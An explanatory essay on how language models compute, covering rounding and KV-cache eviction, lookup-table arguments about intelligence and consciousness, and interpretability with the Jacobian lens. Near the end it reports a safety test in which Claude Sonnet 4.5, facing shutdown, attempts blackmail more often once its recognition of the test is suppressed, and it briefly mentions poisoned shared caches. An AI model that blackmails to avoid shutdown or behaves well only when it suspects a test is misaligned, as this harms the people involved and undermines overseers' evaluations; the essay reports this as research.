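A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding error could send a token to a different one, and the resulting change would be much larger than the error.

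Verma's measurements are compatible with this. Across five kinds of batch, one ordinary Qwen model produced one distinct answer to a prompt and another produced two. A Qwen mixture-of-experts model also produced two, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, another mixture-of-experts model, averaged 3.8. But these models differ in other ways, and Verma did not record which experts they used. An earlier single run had shown a clearer difference between the Qwen models, but it disappeared when the test was repeated.

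Routing could also let other requests affect the output independently of rounding. If an expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from each batch, another user's tokens can take the available places. The output would then depend on what the other requests contain, so the inputs would have to include their tokens. Hydari and Iqbal list expert load among the effects that a seed can't control, but neither they nor Verma measured it.

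### Dropping entries from the cache

Operators often shrink the cache to save memory. One method stores keys and values in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which rounds them more coarsely. Another, called eviction, deletes some entries. *MomentKV* (2026) explains that eviction methods differ in how they choose which entries to delete, but in all of them the model then divides its attention among the entries that remain.

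In the three-token example, position 3 gave shares of 0.198, 0.401 and 0.401 to the three values, and its output was (1.203, 0.599). If the program evicts position 2, the other two shares grow to 0.330 and 0.670, and the output becomes

0.330·(0, 1) + 0.670·(1, 1) = (0.670, 1.000)

This change is far larger than any rounding error, and it removes information. The second token is still in the visible text, but position 3 can no longer read it.

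Evicting entries from the cache can also disrupt the information it holds about the order of the text. Poudel (2025), in *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs*, tested Llama 3 8B on conversations that often ran to more than 30 turns, carrying the cache from each turn to the next. One strategy kept the entries that had received the most attention, and the quality of the answers could fall sharply even when it kept 99% of entries. Poudel attributes this to closing the gaps between the remaining entries, which makes the positions encoded in their keys inconsistent. Keeping one unbroken block from the start of the conversation gave more coherent answers, even though it kept much less of the text.

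Poudel's program always evicted entries when the cache passed a set size, so the tokens still determined the output. If a server instead evicts entries when it runs short of memory, the same conversation can lose different entries on different days. The output is then a function of both the tokens and a record of what the server dropped and when.

### Entries that outlast their text

The opposite mismatch occurs when text is deleted but its effects stay in the cache. In the three-token example, the attention output at position 2 was (1.888, 0.056). The 0.056 comes entirely from the first token, whose value was (0, 1), and it feeds into position 2's key and value at the next layer. If the program then deletes the first token and its cache entries, position 2's next-layer key and value still include that contribution. In a fresh run on the remaining text, the token from position 2 would come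 first and could attend only to itself, so its attention output would be (2, 0).

*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) tests whether models can use such traces by comparing two ways of handling a text that outgrows the context window. One keeps the existing cache entries for recent tokens as older ones drop out. The other reruns the model on only the text still in the window. In one test, an early instruction identified a code as the answer to a later question, then dropped out of the window. The model could still pick out the code when it used the retained entries. When it was rerun, the code was still in the text, but the model couldn't reliably identify it as the answer.

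In a harder test, the code's own entries had also left the cache, but the model still retrieved the code. The information must have survived in the entries of later tokens, which the model had computed while the code was present. These tests show that enough information survived to answer one question, but they don't measure how much else survived or whether anyone could reconstruct the lost text from the cache.

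The same thing happens when someone deletes a passage from the middle of a prompt. *KVEraser* (2026) explains that the cache entries before the passage remain valid, but those after it are contaminated. To erase the passage exactly, the program has to keep the earlier entries and recompute the later ones. If it deletes only the passage's own entries, the model may still use information from the passage. Shared caches raise a related security concern, because altered entries could influence the answer to a prompt that looks normal.

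### Noise or information

| Departure from the ideal function | Extra input that restores a function | Can it bring in content from outside the visible text? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | State of the random number generator | No |
| Different batch size, chip, kernel or use of the cache | Order of the additions | No |
| Experts with limited places | Other users' tokens in the batch | Yes, in principle |
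| Compression or eviction | The rule, or a record of what was dropped | Not by itself; it loses content |
| Cache entries kept after their text is gone | The removed text and the time of its removal | Yes |

To identify which kind of departure has occurred, it helps to change the missing content and check whether the output changes to match. If someone replaced the code in the evicted passage with another, a model that still had access to the traces would give the new code, even though the visible text was the same in both cases. Rounding has no such connection to a particular fact. It can reveal something about the server's load, but not what another user wrote. The size of the effect is a poorer guide, because a rounding error can change a whole proof, while an entry left over from deleted text may not affect the next answer.

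Despite rounding differences, "the tokens determine the output" is a good approximation, and engineers can make it exact by running the model somewhat more slowly. But if the program keeps a cache after removing the text it was computed from, or carries a recurrent state past the window, the visible tokens are not enough to determine the output. Determining it requires the full history of tokens and a record of when the program removed each one.

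## If the tokens fix the output, is anything left to say about the computation?

There is a great deal left to say, because a mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs, and many different procedures can produce the same pairs. Even if the tokens fix the output exactly, with no rounding errors or leftover cache entries, we can't infer from that how the model gets from the tokens to a distribution. People overlook this when they call a language model "just" a table or "just" statistics. The difference between a function and the procedure that computes it is also central to a recent argument that language models can't be conscious.

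### Two ways to add

Suppose two machines add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. One stores the sum of every pair in a table of 100 million cells, so it finds 4,127 + 2,356 by looking up the answer, 6,483. The other adds column by column from the right, carrying 1 whenever a column reaches ten, so it needs only a table of 100 cells for the sums of two single digits.

From their answers alone, we can tell the machines apart only outside this range. The stored table has no cell for 12,345 + 1, while the carrying machine only has to add one more column. To cover all ten-digit numbers, the stored table would need 10²⁰ cells, but the carrying machine would still need only 100.

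Damage also affects them differently. If one cell of the large table is corrupted, one of the 100 million answers is wrong. If the carrying machine's cell for 7 + 8 changes from 15 to 14, the machine gets every sum with a 7 above an 8 in some column wrong. There are 3,940,399 such sums, and each answer is too small by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, or by a total of several of these. Someone who saw only the wrong answers could tell which kind of machine produced them.

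The neuroscientist David Marr made this distinction the basis of a method in his 1982 book *Vision*. He described three levels at which we must understand any machine that processes information, and used a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the total is the same whatever the order of the goods and whether or not the shopper pays for them in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as it may when a child does the addition with a pencil.

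The choice of representation affects what is easy to do. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication awkward. Marr also used errors as evidence about algorithms, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Experiments on human vision convinced him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain did not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but they kept their account of what the brain computes.

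In Marr's terms, "the tokens determine the output" is a claim about the top level, and it describes only what the model computes. Running a model with or without a cache is a choice of algorithm, which belongs to the middle level, and the chips that cause rounding differences belong to the hardware level. Engineers know every multiplication a trained network performs, but not which representations its weights have learned to use. Similarly, a list of every switch in the carrying machine's circuit would not describe carrying. Researchers who measure a model's activations are trying to find this missing middle-level description.

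### Block's conversation machine

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block used a giant table to argue against the view that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. According to the version he attacked, a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. They might choose the replies his imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds a conversation that starts with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies C, the machine finds a conversation that starts with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence. A variant stores the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each possible remark.

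This machine can answer anything sensibly, yet Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it.

Block allowed that an intelligent machine might work differently from a human, and he imagined intelligent Martians who process information very differently from people. He also thought that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, not just that of its designers. His argument makes a language model's internal processing relevant to whether it is intelligent, but doesn't settle whether that processing is the right kind. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes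 that relevance in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal processing, is what counts against its intelligence.

One objection is that nobody could build the table, since Block himself estimated that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replied that logical possibility was enough, because a definition of intelligence fails if something unintelligent could satisfy it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). If two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious, a finite table can cover every such exchange. But the resources the table requires grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, which offers a principled way to distinguish it from a program that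 needs fewer. Block had considered adding a limit on resources to the definition, but answered that this would concede his point, because such a limit is a condition on the internal process.

### How large a language model's table would be

With a vocabulary of 50,000, a table for contexts of twenty tokens would need about 9.5 × 10⁹³ entries, or about 95 trillion for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Each entry would hold 50,000 probabilities.

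The blogger julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, calculates the size of a full lookup table for Pythia-12B, an open model with a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and a context window of 2,048 tokens. The table would take 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, compared with about 40 gigabytes for the model itself.

That figure for the table implies eight bytes per probability. In the same format, 40 gigabytes would hold fewer than 100,000 entries, enough for every one-token context and about one in 50,000 of the 2.6 billion two-token contexts. Pythia therefore can't be storing a separate answer for every context. It has to use the same weights for a vast number of contexts, as the carrying machine uses the same 100 cells for every sum. This doesn't show how good the shared procedure is, and a model may still store some passages word for word.

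### "Just next-token statistics"

If "statistics" means surface counts, the phrase is false of any context that never occurred in the training text, because there is nothing to count. Most such contexts are gibberish that nobody will type, but an ordinary message with a name, a date and a specific question soon becomes unique too, and the model still returns a distribution for it.

When a context didn't appear in the training text, older language models built from counts dropped its earliest words until the rest matched something in the text. They lost whatever the dropped words contributed. Even for those models, the output depended on both the counts and a rule for going beyond them.

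A defender of the phrase could say that it means any pattern learned from text. In that sense it is true of a model trained only to predict text, but it would also be true of a model that had learned from worked examples to add by carrying, so it doesn't distinguish statistics from arithmetic.

The phrase can also refer to the true conditional probabilities. Suppose the context is "7,412 + 1,958 =", and this sum appears nowhere in the training text. If people who write out sums mostly get them right, nearly all the true probability belongs to 9,370. A model could match that probability by carrying, or by estimating the size of the answer and working out the last digit separately. A stored table with the right entry could match it too. The phrase describes only the probabilities, which are the same for all these procedures, so it doesn't specify which procedure the model uses.

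The "true" probabilities also depend on the reference population. They would be different for sums written by accountants than for sums written by seven-year-olds. After reinforcement learning, the model's output need not estimate the frequencies in any existing body of text.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the slogan confuses levels. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone solving a mathematics problem is not thinking about either. Similarly, training rewards accurate prediction, but the resulting mechanism can be anything that predicts well. Researchers found that even to predict line breaks, Anthropic's model Claude tracks its place in the line with curves in a six-dimensional space. The comparison with evolution is good evidence that a mechanism needn't resemble the target that shaped it, but much weaker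 evidence for the essay's further suggestion that the model's mechanism is probably a world-model like a person's.

### Hoel's argument against consciousness

Systems that behave identically but differ internally have posed a problem for theories of consciousness based on internal structure. Integrated information theory links consciousness to a measure called Φ, which depends on how a system's parts affect one another. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) summarises the "unfolding argument" against it: for any system with feedback and a positive Φ, there is a system without feedback that behaves identically and has a Φ of zero. Under the theory, the first system is therefore conscious and the second is not, even though no behavioural test can distinguish them.

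In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel extends this reasoning to language models. He argues that researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing its prediction, based on a system's internal workings, with an inference from what the system says or does. Replacing the system with another that has the same inputs and outputs leaves the inference unchanged. If the prediction changes, the two no longer match and the theory is false. If no such replacement can ever change the prediction, then it depends only on behaviour, as the inference does, so no test could refute the theory, which Hoel calls trivial.

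Hoel then compares three systems with the same inputs and outputs: a lookup table, a network with a single hidden layer, and a language model. The table has no internal dynamics on which a theory could base a prediction, so only a trivial theory could call it conscious. Any property that the model has and the table lacks, such as many layers, differs between systems that behave identically, so a theory based on it would be false by the reasoning above. He concludes that no acceptable theory could count a language model as conscious, and therefore that language models are not conscious.

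The argument needs these premises:

1. There is a true theory of consciousness that is falsifiable and not trivial.
2. Evidence about a language model's consciousness comes only from its inputs and outputs.
3. The model has substitutes with the same inputs and outputs, at least mathematically, and some of them could be conscious only on a trivial theory.
4. If swapping in such a substitute makes a theory's predictions consistently disagree with the behavioural evidence, the theory is false.

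Hoel's disproof rests on equivalence. He brings in continual learning afterwards to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out human consciousness. Experience changes people, so they can answer the same question differently the next time, and a fixed table can't reproduce this. A theory that ties consciousness to the learning process would therefore escape the problem of fixed substitutes. A deployed model doesn't learn in this way because its weights stay fixed. The disproof also tacitly depends on this lack of learning, since a fixed table can match a model only if the model's function stays fixed. Hoel treats continual learning as at most necessary for consciousness, not sufficient, and his argument doesn't rule out consciousness during training.

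### Replies to Hoel

julianrdcosta objects to the third premise. Nobody could build Pythia's table, so nobody could observe its behaviour, and there would be no inference to hold fixed. In a comment under the post, Hoel answers that falsification shouldn't depend on resources. If physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, its size would not save the theory. He adds that the table is only one of several substitutes.

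One of these is the shortest program that computes the same function. It can't be longer than the model's program, so the objection about size doesn't apply. But nobody knows how this program works internally, and a theory might imply the same verdict for it and the model because the two share some mechanism. To show that such a theory fails, Hoel still needs a substitute without that mechanism, such as the table. His method for turning the table into a single-layer network uses one unit for every possible input, so that network is as impossible to build as the table.

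*Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, a post by the blogger jackmastermind, disputes the first two premises. It argues that computation, like consciousness, isn't directly observable and has no theory of the kind Hoel demands, yet nobody concludes that language models don't compute. The post also imagines medieval scholars who agree to identify water by its appearance. A different liquid that looked the same would then seem to refute the theory that water is H₂O, when the fault lay in the test. One could instead find out what enables people to report experiences and feel pain, then look for it elsewhere.

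Hoel considers a similar proposal, to test theories only on humans and ignore the reports of substitutes. He objects that a language model's behaviour would then provide no evidence that it is conscious. That is a problem for anyone who believes in machine consciousness because of what chatbots say, but someone who relies on similarities of mechanism can accept it.

*Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, an earlier post by the same blogger, jacktlab, argues that Hoel's framework excludes two positions by assumption. Illusionists hold that there is nothing to explain about consciousness beyond the causes of people's reports and related behaviour. Interactionist dualists hold that a non-physical mind acts on matter. Hoel replied that both positions are extreme and would imply that language models aren't conscious. The blogger disputes that dualism has this implication. An illusionist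 could still ask whether a model has the functional states that make pain matter in people.

Another reply to the unfolding argument accepts that the systems behave alike but denies that this makes them equivalent in the relevant way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives the example of a system with two binary internal variables that receives a binary input at each step and outputs one of the variables. If the starting state is fixed, a table of the system's outputs for every input history of up to ten steps has 2,046 entries. The table gives the same outputs but has no counterpart to the two interacting variables. On this account, the unfolding argument shows that the systems produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but not that they share a mechanism.

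Supporters of integrated information theory already accept that two functionally equivalent systems can differ in experience, as Larissa Albantakis explains in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025). Hoel would ask what observation could ever support that claim. The two sides disagree about whether findings on mechanisms in humans can justify conclusions about systems whose behaviour is a poor guide to their experience.

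Functionalists, who identify mental states by their causal roles, have a different response. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) considers a universal computer that simulates another machine. The two pass through different states, but the functional relations between those states correspond, so a functionalist theory can make compatible predictions for both. This response applies to simulations but not to a lookup table, which has no intermediate states to match. Hoel replies to functionalists that a theory is trivial if its predictions always follow the inputs and outputs.

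Hoel's exemption for people faces a difficulty, because whether a system is static depends on what counts as its input. Block's tree machine, for example, receives one remark at a time and keeps its place in the tree, so the same remark can get a different reply later in the conversation. Hoel defines a static system as one whose earlier inputs can't cause it to answer the same input differently, so the tree machine isn't static if each remark counts as an input. It becomes static if the whole conversation counts as its input, which is how Hoel treats language models. A model with a key–value cache can likewise be described by the one-token function g_θ or the whole-text function f_θ. In principle, one could also treat a person as static by counting everything that ever happened to them as the input.

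Earlier inputs affect later outputs in both people and language models, so that alone can't separate the two. Hoel points to other differences. In *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, a post on his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he writes that a person has to learn during a conversation in order to follow it, while a model receives the whole conversation again with every prompt. In a comment on the newsletter, he adds that a model's "in-context learning" isn't real learning, because no weights change. His paper also suggests that consciousness may require learning without a separate memory that the system reads and writes. This would distinguish brains from both the tree machine and a model with a cache, but it is a further hypothesis that doesn't follow from equivalence.

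### Copying or rebuilding a conversation

When a long conversation moves from one server to another, the operator can copy the cache, or send only the text and let the new server rebuild the cache by prefill. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe rebuilding as standard practice, because caches are expensive to store and move. They ask whether the same individual continues through the move, assuming that a language model has anything like a mind.

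The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that successive forward passes share only the transcript and the weights. He thinks this is too little for a persisting mind, and calls the apparent partner in a conversation an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply by pointing to the keys and values, which later passes reuse from earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, which has 8 key-value heads in each of 80 layers, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to the 100 earlier positions, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers. The transcript and the weights fix all these numbers, so the connections add no information. They do add a direct causal route from earlier computation to later computation. Whether that answers Birch depends on whether continuity requires such a route or only sufficiently similar states.

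When the same model rebuilds its cache on a new server, Beckmann and Butlin think the server may host a new individual that begins by repeating its predecessor's history, or a single individual may continue while its states are reconstructed. Copying the cache avoids the question, but a different model can't use the first model's keys and values. They imagine switching models partway through a rhyming couplet, after the first model has planned to end with "rabbit". The second model would form its own plan from the text and might end with "habit". The philosopher David Chalmers holds that one individual can persist through such a switch, while Beckmann and Butlin think that one mind has replaced another.

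| Change | Keys and values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Same model, cache copied | Identical |
| Same model, cache rebuilt from the full text | The same apart from rounding |
| Same model, cache rebuilt after part of the text was deleted | Traces of the deleted part are gone |
| Different model | New ones, in a form the old model couldn't use |

In the third case, a copied cache would have kept those traces, so the choice between copying and rebuilding can change the answer.

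The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026), in *Where is it like to be a language model?*, argues that the cache is irrelevant to these questions. He considers the model to be a single forward pass and the cache to be "normal computer" outside it, because a model without a cache gives the same response more slowly. But a model without a cache still recomputes the keys and values inside each forward pass, so the comparison shows only that storing them is optional. Sloan also describes the forward pass as taking in every token at once. This is true of prefill but not of decoding with a cache, so what happens inside a forward pass depends on whether there is a cache.

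Some forum participants argue that prefill and decoding must involve the same experience, if they involve any, because no component of the network can detect which is happening. The order of the work does differ: during prefill, position 100 goes through the first layer before position 1 reaches the second, whereas during decoding, position 1 goes through every layer before position 2 begins. But each vector depends on the same earlier vectors either way. Marr treated the choice between serial and parallel processing as a matter of algorithm, since a programmer can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one.

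Besides timing, the one difference is that decoding uses the next-token distribution. The activations at the latest position produce this distribution, and the decoder draws the next token from it. During prefill, the next token is already in the text, so the program doesn't use the distribution. If a fault altered the activations at "hunger" in the rhyming couplet, the model might write a different next word during decoding. During prefill, the next word would stay the same, but the altered keys and values could still affect words written later.

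People who think that only the computation at each position matters can regard prefill as a complete repetition. Those who think it also matters that a state can affect the next word will regard it as incomplete, because the text is already fixed during prefill. This difference could have practical consequences for model welfare. If a conversation had involved suffering, then on the first view rebuilding its cache would repeat the suffering, but copying the cache would not.

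## What goes on inside the model while it chooses one token?

Researchers can record every activation in a model, but they still have to find out what the numbers represent and whether the model uses them. Experiments have shown that, while choosing the next token, models represent things that appear in neither the preceding text nor the chosen token. Replacing one of these representations with another often changes the model's answer to fit the replacement.

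### What counts as evidence

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model computes the sum in "7,412 + 1,958 =" in its middle layers. She could train a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some property from the model's activations. If the probe gets 9,370 from layer 20, the model may have computed the sum by then. But attention has also brought information about the two numbers into the activations at the last position, so a powerful enough probe could learn to add them itself.

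Restricting the probe to simple formulas reduces this problem, but the model may still represent something without using it. A listener can work out a car's speed from the noise of its engine, even though the noise doesn't move the car.

Some apparent discoveries are also accidents of the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reports that probes, and even some methods that intervene on activations, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still vary with the tokens, so a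 probe can find patterns in them.

A stronger test is to edit the representation and check for a specific result. If the researcher changes the activations that stand for 9,370 so that they stand for 9,380, the model should write 9,380. If it writes gibberish, the edit may have broken something. The researcher should also try equally large edits in random directions, to check that the effect depends on the edit's content and not just its size.

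### Board states, beliefs and state capitals

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The network received only the names of squares, but the researchers could use probes to recover the state of each square from its activations. When they edited the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Their probes were non-linear, so the probes may have computed some of the board state themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if it distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white.

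Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. The best way to predict such a sequence is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. The researchers recovered these probabilities from the residual stream with a linear formula. The network also represented some beliefs differently even though they implied the same next-token distribution and differed only in what they implied about later tokens. Because this result comes from reading activations, it is weaker evidence than the Othello edits that the network uses what it represents.

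In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate representation of Texas, and replacing it with one of California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same task in terms of neurons, the individual units in the part of each layer that processes each position separately. They found small sets of neurons that map the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the output.

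### The Jacobian lens

Each of these studies looked for a representation that the researchers had thought of in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more general method, which finds the words that an activation disposes a model to say. Anthropic published the paper in July 2026, and most of the experiments used its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

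The method starts from small nudges. Let h(i, ℓ) again be the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ. A slight change to this vector spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position i and at later positions. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each number in a final vector changes per unit of change in each number of h(i, ℓ). The Jacobian lens uses an average of these tables:

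J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, ℓ) over all i, all j ≥ i, and many texts

where L is the last layer. The researchers used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h at layer ℓ, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to score every vocabulary entry at the end of a forward pass. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely, on average, to output.

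Averaging over texts separates what an activation means from how the model uses it in a particular text. Suppose a direction in the middle layers represents spiders. Moving the activation along that direction might raise the score of "8" in a question about legs, and of "silk" in a passage about webs. Most such effects are specific to one text and shrink in the average, but a higher score for "spider" recurs across texts.

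The average includes later positions because a concept can matter long before the model writes it, and a measure limited to the current position would favour the next token. The main findings also held when the researchers counted only the current position or only later ones.

Two older methods produce similar lists of words. The logit lens skips J(ℓ) and scores a middle-layer vector as if it came from the last layer, which gives mostly noise in earlier layers. The tuned lens applies a correction to each layer, trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to give the answer without the intermediate steps. On a question that required identifying Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but the best at finding intermediate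 concepts that the researchers knew the question required.

At each layer, every vocabulary entry has a lens vector, the direction that represents that entry. These vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so a combination of enough of them can produce any activation. The researchers therefore consider only combinations of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They call the set of activations that these combinations can produce the J-space. In the middle layers, the J-space part accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

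### Counting to five while thinking of something else

In response to one prompt, "Count to five and introspect deeply," Sonnet 4.5 wrote the numbers. As it did so, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, which tracked the model's progress, along with "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the next token replaced these words.

In a more controlled version, the model was told to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word was "orange" across a range of layers, then changed in the last layers to "edly", the rest of the word. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers. These concepts almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention them. However, mentioning a concept in the prompt worked nearly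 as well as telling the model to concentrate on it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can represent one topic while writing about another, but weaker evidence that it controls what it represents.

Many of the words that the lens finds are neither repeated from the input nor predictions of the next token. "Halfway" was not in the prompt, and the model never wrote it. Across ordinary text, the top words in the middle layers seldom matched the token that the model chose next, and the match improved sharply only in the last few layers. The same word also tended to stay at the top over several neighbouring positions, even as the next token changed. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results about Anthropic, the lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model left the results out of its answer and did not mention any suspicion.

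Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the model as having such a word "on its mind". The measurement supports only the claim that the activation would make the word more likely, now or later, on average over many texts. In that loose sense "fraud" is still a prediction, because the model might go on to say it if asked. But a count of which tokens follow the search results would not include "fraud" if the model never wrote it.

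### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens gave "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answered "8". They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, and the answer changed to "6".

If V is a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for the two words, the edit is

c = V⁺h

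h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the amounts of the two vectors in h, and σ exchanges them. As a simple example, let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and the one for "ant" be (0, 1, 0). An activation of (3, 0.5, 2) contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", so the edit turns it into (0.5, 3, 2). The last entry stays the same, as does everything else in a real activation that the two lens vectors don't cover.

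The researchers tested 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step and chose the replacement for that step at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap may have inserted the answer directly, if the vector for "ant" already contained a little of "6". To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The concept swaps took effect earlier than the answer swaps, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the concept to arrive at the answer.

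Another experiment supports the distinction between information that can be read from the model and information the model uses. For 90 questions, the researchers built a probe direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed. The remainder therefore had little effect on the answer except through the J-space.

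The model can also use the same vector to answer different kinds of question. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The swaps were tested on 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, including 42 country swaps but none of the 48 number swaps. At double strength, 101 succeeded. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

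Other tasks ignored the swap altogether. The researchers gave the model passages in a language that the text never named, and exchanged the vector for that language with another. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
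| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all these tasks, so a word can appear there without affecting the result. In a similar test with line lengths, the model broke lines at about the right column although no number appeared in the lens. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and it answered "46". A swap from the forties to the sixties changed the answer to "65" but didn't change where the model broke its lines. The model evidently keeps a count for line breaks in some other form and produces a version it can report when a question requires one.

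A related swap changed the rhyme that a model had planned for the end of a line, and with it an earlier word.

### Suppressing the J-space

The swaps change one concept at a time. In a broader experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the components for any word among the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit wouldn't simply stop the model from writing its answer. They used three strengths, which differed in how many layers they covered.

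When the edit was strongest, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. At most positions in ordinary documents, the edit changed the predictions much less. Where it did change them, the text stayed fluent but became more generic, as if information about the topic or historical setting had been lost.

The researchers then tested the model on 14 tasks. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, locating an answer in a passage, and judging sentiment or grammar. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, simple ciphers and two-step questions. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written steps could hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had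 to keep in its activations.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the split between the tasks that survived and those that failed to a difference between automatic and flexible processing. The split isn't simply between language and reasoning, since translating and writing sonnets are language tasks. But suppressing word-like directions might mainly disrupt the recall of words that aren't in the text. In most of the tasks that survived, the answer is a given option, a short label or a phrase already in the text, while in the tasks that failed the model has to supply the content itself. The Spanish passage is some evidence for their interpretation, because the model had to supply new words to continue it and did so in Spanish despite the swap.

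More selective suppression can change a decision. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers removed the lens vectors for these and related words, such as "simulation", and ran the model 180 times with and without them. The model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 71% of runs with the vectors and 3% without them. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

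### What the lens misses

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so in the safety test it could register "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". For words that span several tokens, the researchers built vectors by averaging activations from passages in which the word would come next. Using these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The readout is also only a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without any indication of how the model relates them.

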